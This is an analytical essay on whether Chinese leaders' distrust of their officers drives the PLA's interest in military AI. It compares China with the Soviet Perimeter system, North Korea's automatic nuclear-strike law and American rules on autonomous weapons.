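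Lim's objection applies mainly to systems that would help a weak commander run a campaign, which the substitution thesis depends on. It doesn't apply to a large part of the AI programme, because much of what the PLA has asked for is software that finds and tracks targets.

Even with sensors, people still have to label the images and decide whether the finished system works. A company that wants to be paid, or an officer who wants to show progress, can choose easy tests. The punishment of eight arms-industry figures in October suggests that Xi distrusts the people who make the equipment as well as the people who use it.

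Sensors might also help the army catch officers who lie. If each vehicle automatically recorded when its engine last ran, software could compare those records with the brigade's report. A commander who wanted to exaggerate would then have to tamper with the vehicles too. This would make decision-support systems more reliable, but the army would have to check its officers' reports before using them.

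### Other reasons to buy AI

Competition with the United States explains much of China's interest in military AI, whether or not Xi distrusts his officers. RAND (2026), an American research organisation, describes intelligentization as one of Xi's top priorities and links it to the goal of matching or surpassing the American military by mid-century. Tirk writes that the PLA is supposed to become an intelligentized force by 2035. *China's AI Arsenal* itself lists Chinese projects that resemble American ones, including large numbers of cheap drones and networks that connect command centres with troops and weapons. The Pentagon wants these things too, so Chinese requests for them are weak evidence of what Xi thinks of his generals.

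The PLA wants some software that American planning projects emphasise less, such as programs to predict unrest and to identify foreigners' political views. These would give leaders more information about other countries, which they would presumably want even if they trusted every officer.

The PLA's lack of combat experience is another good explanation for Xi's interest in AI. Culver says the PLA has had to learn mainly by watching the Americans. The Foreign Policy Research Institute describes Chinese war games and simulations as an attempt to make up for this inexperience. Nouwens adds that better simulations would train the troops and produce data for a future "command brain".

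This explanation overlaps with the substitution thesis, because a ruler might not trust an inexperienced officer to win. The two differ in whether the software trains the officer or does his work for him. A simulator that lets him practise a landing 50 times should make him a better commander, but a program that writes his plan may leave him as inexperienced as before. According to *China's AI Arsenal*, Chinese officers and soldiers already use AI to simulate battlefields and model their competitors' behaviour. The military would have less reason to train them this way if it had given up on its officers.

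Fashion probably plays a part too. Once Xi had made AI a priority, any institute that wanted money had a reason to include AI in its proposals. Many of the known requests were for small, quick projects, which suit both experimenters and officials who need to show progress.

The purges may have strengthened this motive. ABC Color reports that, in a speech published on 15 October, Xi complained that some orders were carried out wrongly or not at all. An officer who has seen his superiors purged will want to be seen obeying, and buying AI is an easy way to obey. The purges could therefore increase the army's demand for AI even if Xi never considered using it in place of his generals.

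Rivalry with the United States and lack of experience explain most of what the PLA is known to want from AI. Xi's distrust of his officers isn't needed to explain a program that recognises submarines, for example, but it may add to the appeal of software for senior headquarters, where many posts are empty or temporarily filled.

### Machines that watch soldiers

AI could help address disloyalty if it were used to monitor officers rather than advise them. It would then do part of the political commissar's job without taking over any of the commander's. There is little published evidence that the PLA uses AI this way, and most of it concerns plans or people other than officers.

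The most direct sign of interest is a June 2026 call for papers on political work and technology from the National University of Defense Technology. Its 33 topics include "smart political work" and the use of large language models, digital humans and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks by themselves). Others concern political work in unmanned warfare and new ways for Party committees to lead operations in an intelligentized war. The topic on Party committees suggests someone in the army has noticed that committees meet too slowly.

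Another topic is the "value alignment" of models for political work. The term normally means making an AI system's behaviour fit the values its developers or users want, which here would presumably be the Party's. This comes closer than most Chinese writing on military AI to treating a machine's political reliability as a problem. But it concerns models for political work, so it doesn't show that anyone is checking the ideology of a drone or a planning program.

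The list doesn't explicitly mention testing soldiers' loyalty. A call for papers also shows only what the organisers want people to study, not whether the university received any good proposals or whether any unit is using them.

In July 2022, a research institute in Hefei posted a video about software that monitored a person's reactions while he read Party material on a screen, according to VOA (2022). The institute said it would use the software on Party members to strengthen their determination to "listen to the party and follow the party". The video caused a public outcry. The announcement concerned Party members in general, and it doesn't show that the army adopted the software or that the software could tell a believer from someone feigning interest.

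A system already in use has a much more modest purpose. In April 2021, PLA Daily (2021) described a recruitment platform in Guizhou province that kept records on more than 20,000 people involved in choosing new soldiers, including the police officers who check recruits' political backgrounds. The platform recorded their qualifications, when they had worked on recruitment and how they had performed. Staff also had to enter each medical examination result with the name of the person responsible, and any later change left a trace. The platform makes it harder to bend the rules for a recruit, but it doesn't judge whether he is loyal.

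The army has also used social credit, a set of Chinese schemes that record and punish bad behaviour. The Strategist's *Social credit and the Chinese military* (2020) cites a 2018 article, reposted on the military's official website, that said soldiers who applied to leave were likely to get a black mark on their records. This pressures soldiers to stay, but it needs only a list of names, not AI.

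Probasco and colleagues found requests for scores based on dangerous websites. These would come closer to a loyalty test if the army meant the scores for its own soldiers, but it is unclear whether it did.

Disloyal officers are rare, so even a fairly accurate loyalty test could flag more loyal officers than disloyal ones. Suppose 100 officers out of 10,000 are disloyal, and a program catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 5% of the loyal ones. It will flag 90 disloyal officers and 495 loyal ones, so about 85% of those flagged will be loyal. Commissars could investigate all 585, which is easier than investigating 10,000. But a frightened commissar might instead recommend dismissing everyone on the list, because nobody would blame him for being too careful.

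The developers would also need examples of disloyal officers to train the program. The Party's verdicts are the obvious source, but they can change suddenly. Before the Party's verdict on Zhang Youxia changed on 24 January 2026, a program trained on such verdicts would probably have rated him among the most loyal officers in China.

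## Do Russia, North Korea and the United States talk about control differently?

Chinese military writers want a commander to make the final decision because machines make mistakes, can't explain their decisions and can't be held responsible. An American or Russian officer might want this for the same reasons. If the worry about controlling machines comes from authoritarian rule, Russian and North Korean military writers should sound like Chinese ones, and American writers should sound different. If it comes from the military profession, writers in all four countries should sound much alike.

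The Soviet Union and North Korea both had to decide what their nuclear forces should do if an attack killed their leaders. A dead ruler can't punish officers for disobeying, so a regime that distrusts its officers should most want a machine in their place in that situation.

### What had to happen before Perimeter fired

In the 1970s Soviet engineers designed a system called Perimeter so that the country could strike back after losing its leadership. Blair (1993) describes a test on 13 November 1984, in which two Soviet long-range missiles were launched 40 minutes apart. The first apparently broadcast a launch order that triggered the launch of the second. American intelligence tracked both missiles, but the test looked routine. The system went into service in 1985, according to Beudot's *Nuclear Nihilism, Creating the Soviet Dead Hand*, a paper in a student journal.

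That paper describes the sensors and missiles, and IEEE Spectrum's *Russia's Doomsday Device Supposedly Still Active and Being Upgraded* explains the checks in between. Together they give roughly this sequence:

1. In a crisis, a senior official switches the system on.
2. Sensors look for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, such as tremors, flashes of light and jumps in air pressure.
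3. If they find any, the system checks its links to the General Staff. If the links work and there are no further signs of attack for some time, probably between 15 minutes and an hour, it shuts down. Somebody who can order a counterattack is presumably still alive.
4. If the links are dead, the system gives launch authority to whoever is on duty in a protected bunker, bypassing the normal chain of command.
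5. The people in the bunker decide whether to launch.
6. If they do, command missiles take off and broadcast launch codes to the surviving nuclear missiles, which can fly even if their own crews are dead.

The person on duty might be a minister sent there during the crisis, or a 25-year-old just out of a military academy.

Blair wrote that the system could launch thousands of warheads "automatically", which seems to leave no room for that person's decision. He may have meant the final stage, when missiles leave their silos without crews. Soviet planners reportedly also considered and rejected a version with nobody in the bunker, in which a computer would have ordered the strike. Outsiders know about this mostly from the recollections of retired officers and designers, who don't all agree on how automatic the finished system was. One of them was Valery Yarynich, a veteran of the Soviet rocket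 forces. Hoffman (2012) credits him in an obituary with taking personal risks to break through the secrecy.

Yarynich and another insider, Zheleznyakov, said that Perimeter's designers wanted it to restrain Soviet leaders, according to a Wired magazine passage quoted in WarfareSims' blog post *Perimeter, again*. A leader who hears that missiles are coming has a few minutes to fire his own before he loses them. If he knows that the country can retaliate without him, he can wait and see whether the warning is false. Designers have a reason to describe a doomsday system as a safety measure, but Perimeter's secrecy lends their story some support, because a system that the Americans had never heard of could not deter them.

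Perimeter is poor evidence that the Soviets thought people were the weak link. The men in the bunker might well have seen no point in killing millions of Americans on behalf of a government that no longer existed. Suppose there were three of them, as Beudot writes, and each had a 20% chance of refusing, independently of the others. The counterattack would fail about 49% of the time if all three had to agree, but less than 1% of the time if any one of them could launch alone. It isn't clear which rule applied. A computer would have removed the risk of refusal, but by most accounts the Soviets chose to keep people in the system.

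They had good reason to fear the computer more. In September 1983, a few weeks after Soviet officers shot down a Korean airliner, a new early-warning system reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that it was a false alarm. A general in any country could draw the same lesson from that incident.

The United States also prepared for the death of its leaders. It put radio transmitters on some of its missiles to broadcast launch orders, and President Eisenhower authorised certain commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons if they could not reach him. Eisenhower's commanders held this authority in peacetime, whereas Perimeter granted it only after an official had switched the system on, the sensors had detected explosions and the General Staff had gone silent. Soviet leaders may have set these conditions because they trusted their generals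 less, or because they were more afraid of an accident.

### North Korea's automatic strike

North Korea's September 2022 law on nuclear forces has two provisions that seem to contradict each other. *New North Korea law outlines nuclear arms use, including preemptive strikes* reports that one gives Kim Jong Un "all decisive powers" over nuclear weapons. Under the other, if an attack by hostile forces endangers the command and control system, "a nuclear strike shall be launched automatically and immediately", as The Business Standard's *Kim Jong Un's 'decapitation' fears shine through* quotes the state news agency.

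The Arms Control Association's *North Korea Passes Nuclear Law* helps to reconcile them. It reports that the strike is to follow an "operation plan decided in advance". If Kim approves the plan while he is alive, he has still made the decision, and his officers only carry it out.

"Automatically" in the North Korean clause could mean that machines would launch the strikes without human action, or that people would carry them out without first asking the leader. The clause reads more like a standing order to people, because it mentions a plan but no sensors or computers. The analyst Ankit Panda thought the wording might mean that a senior official would authorise the strikes if Kim died.

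Unlike an automated launch, a standing order depends on people to judge that its condition applies and then to carry it out. That judgment is hard because the law requires only that the command system be in danger. If a missile base loses contact with Pyongyang during a joint American and South Korean exercise, its commander can't easily tell whether Kim is dead or a cable has failed. APLN's *Comparing North Korea’s Nuclear Forces Policy Laws* warns that the clause greatly increases the risk of nuclear use through accident or miscommunication. The commander must also still be willing to obey when Kim, whom he feared, is gone and an American counterstrike is likely to kill his family.

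The clause was probably meant for foreign readers. South Korean and American forces have practised a "decapitation strike", an attack meant to kill the leadership, and a published promise of retaliation gives them a reason not to attempt one. Uncertainty about exactly what "automatically" means helps deter them. The Korea Economic Institute's *DPRK’s Law on the Nuclear Forces Policy* suggests that the regime also wanted to reassure China and Russia that it was managing its weapons responsibly.

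Changes to the formal rules have left Kim in charge. A 2013 law gave authority to the supreme commander of the army, and the 2022 law gives it to the president of state affairs. Kim holds both posts. The newer law also created an organisation to assist him, which APLN expects to be very nominal. In September 2023 parliament wrote the nuclear policy into the constitution. DW's *North Korea enshrines nuclear weapons in constitution* (2023) reports Kim's statement that nobody would be allowed to flout it. In April 2024 state media described a drill in which rocket units practised switching to a nuclear counterattack after an alert, practice they need if people will do the launching.

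### Russia's robots and Russia's mutiny

Robert Work supported his hypothesis about authoritarian regimes partly with Valery Gerasimov's forecast of a fully robotic unit that could fight on its own. Gerasimov made the forecast in a 2013 article on the future of war, then asked how Russia should fight an enemy that had such robots. He was at least as interested in defending against them as in owning them, and he did not suggest in the article that robots would be more obedient than Russian soldiers.

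Other Russian officials have been more enthusiastic, but for reasons that have little to do with obedience. In 2020 Vitaly Davydov, then deputy head of Russia's military research foundation, predicted that robots would gradually replace living soldiers because they could act faster and more accurately. The same argument would be unremarkable coming from an American general.

At the UN talks on autonomous weapons, Russian diplomats have accepted that people should keep control, and have said that an operator or a higher-level control system should be able to intervene or switch a weapon off. But they want each state to choose its own form of control. China's diplomats likewise leave the regulation of "acceptable" weapons to each country. The two countries split in the General Assembly vote of October 2026, when Russia voted with the United States against negotiations and China abstained. A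 government's position on a treaty evidently doesn't depend much on whether it is democratic.

The war in Ukraine has pushed Russia further towards autonomous weapons. In 2025 Russia set up a separate branch for unmanned systems, and some of its drones now use cameras and onboard software to keep following a target after jamming cuts the operator's link. Ukraine faces the same jamming and has built drones that do the same, so the Russian drones are not evidence of how far Vladimir Putin trusts his troops.

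Putin had a strong reason to distrust his own forces in June 2023. Yevgeny Prigozhin's Wagner mercenaries took over a military headquarters in Rostov and drove towards Moscow, shooting down several aircraft on the way. Few soldiers on the ground tried to stop them. Armed drones that obeyed only the Kremlin might have halted the column, so anyone who wanted to argue for loyal machines had a good example.

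No Russian official is known to have argued that robots would protect against mutiny. After Wagner's mutiny, the government turned to traditional coup-proofing. It told Wagner's fighters to sign contracts with the defence ministry, go home or leave for Belarus. Prigozhin, their leader, died in a plane crash two months after the mutiny. The head of the National Guard, an internal security force that answers to Putin, said that his men would get tanks. The silence about AI is only weak evidence of what Putin thinks, because an official who recommended robots as a protection against mutiny would be implying that another mutiny was likely.

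### The American rule and the order to rewrite it

The American rule on autonomous weapons is Department of Defense *Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version. It covers weapons that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. Their commanders and operators must be able to apply "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must review certain weapons before development and again before troops receive them.

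The Pentagon's directive doesn't require a person to approve each attack. A captain who switches his ship's missile defence to automatic and then watches may be exercising an appropriate level of judgment, but the directive has never clearly defined that level. PLA Daily called for commanders to make the final decision in its New Year's Eve article. Its wording was stricter than the Pentagon's, but only the directive is binding.

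A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026, NSPM-11, required the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. One aim was to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", as quoted by Senator Ruben Gallego's office. The deadline passed in early September, and the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version since.

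CSIS, a Washington think tank, wants the new version to cover more than the weapon by counting the whole chain of software, from the first sighting to the attack, as a weapon system in its own right. The same gap exists in China, where a person may give the order to fire after software has chosen the target.

Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, a week after the memorandum. He feared that a hurried revision would shorten testing, make it harder for commanders to exercise judgment, and endanger American troops and their allies. Other Americans defend human judgment for similarly practical reasons. Ramos (2026) draws on his time in a Ranger platoon in Afghanistan in *We Shot the Wrong People*. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University, interviewed for Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026), wants soldiers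 to recognise when they shouldn't simply accept a machine's answer. Chinese writers worry about automation bias in much the same terms.

The Senate's armed services committee has tried to put the principle into law. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes the draft the committee finished on 10 June. Operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon, intervene and stop it. The weapon would have to record how it selected targets, and the Pentagon would have to collect data on failures and near misses. The draft would also forbid using AI for any decision to launch a nuclear weapon, though not for choosing nuclear targets. But it also urges the Pentagon to use autonomous weapons as much as possible.

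None of this is law yet. The House has passed its own defence bill, but the full Senate had not taken up the committee's version by mid-November, according to *Defense Readout* (2026), a briefing from the law firm Greenberg Traurig. If Congress doesn't pass a compromise before 3 January 2027, both bills expire. Hegseth had already announced an Autonomous Warfare Command in September to speed up the use of drones across the armed forces. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that it should begin operating by October 2027. According to the memo, Hegseth is expected to delegate whatever powers he already has if Congress doesn't legislate for the command.

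### What the same words can't show

Other democracies use similar language. The Cove, an Australian army website, lists Britain's "appropriate human oversight", NATO's "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and the "meaningful human control" that 42 states called for in September 2025, phrases that would all fit in PLA Daily.

The PLA's insistence on human control is therefore weak evidence that Chinese leaders fear disloyalty. Suppose an analyst starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that they do. If he expects 95% of armies whose leaders fear disloyalty to insist on human control, and 90% of other armies to do so, then reading that insistence in PLA Daily should raise his estimate to only about 51%.

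American language also can't show that Chinese leaders don't fear for the Party's control. Two armies can want the same thing for different reasons, and a Chinese officer with that fear could safely express it as a worry about errors. The comparison removes one piece of evidence but leaves open what Chinese leaders privately believe. It also relies on uneven sources, a published American rule and a few clauses of a North Korean law written partly to frighten foreigners.

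The armies do differ in who can check what they claim and in whom the commander must satisfy.

| | Stated position | Commander ultimately answers to | Who outside the armed forces can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | A human commander should make the final decision | The Party, and Xi personally as chairman | Party bodies, which rarely publish what they find |
| Russia | People keep control in whatever form the state chooses | Putin | Nobody who is clearly independent of the president |
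| North Korea | Kim decides, with a planned strike if an attack endangers his command system | Kim | Nobody |
| United States | People exercise "appropriate levels" of judgment | An elected president, under laws that Congress passes | Congress and its auditors, the courts and the press, within limits of secrecy |

In 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits for Congress, surveyed officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Four said their projects' requirements didn't match the department's principles for responsible AI, and three didn't know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system once it was in use, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Military Times reports that the office in charge of those principles had filled three of its ten posts, and that 29 of the 64 measures in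 its plan were unfinished.

An audit of the PLA might find something better or worse, but foreigners and ordinary Chinese people would be unlikely to see it. The Pentagon also withholds a good deal of information. DefenseScoop (2023) found that officials repeatedly declined to identify any weapon that had gone through the review for autonomous systems. Outsiders can therefore read the American rule and learn how well the Pentagon staffs the office that promotes its principles, but they can't see how officials applied the rule to a particular drone.

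American suppliers can also object in public, though doing so carries risk. In early 2026 the AI company Anthropic refused to drop contract terms that barred the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance of Americans. The Arms Control Association calls the Pentagon's response unprecedented and coercive. A Chinese company that publicly opposed the Central Military Commission would presumably take a much greater risk.

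Voters can also change who oversees the Pentagon. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, and Adam Smith, who is in line to chair the House armed services committee, has named this oversight as his party's first priority there. Xi's commission has no outside critics waiting to take over, and he has removed most of its members himself.

For an army's obedience, the most important difference is what each system expects of the person it keeps in charge. American soldiers swear to support the Constitution, and the law requires them to refuse a clearly illegal order, although one who refuses wrongly may face a court-martial. The human in the loop of an American weapon must therefore sometimes refuse an order. In China in 1989, Xu Qinxian believed that the Party's rules allowed him to decline an order that he thought would have terrible consequences, and a court sent him to prison.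 PLA Daily insists on a human commander so that an officer can correct the machine's mistakes, but the Party has given that officer little reason to think he may also correct the Party's mistakes.
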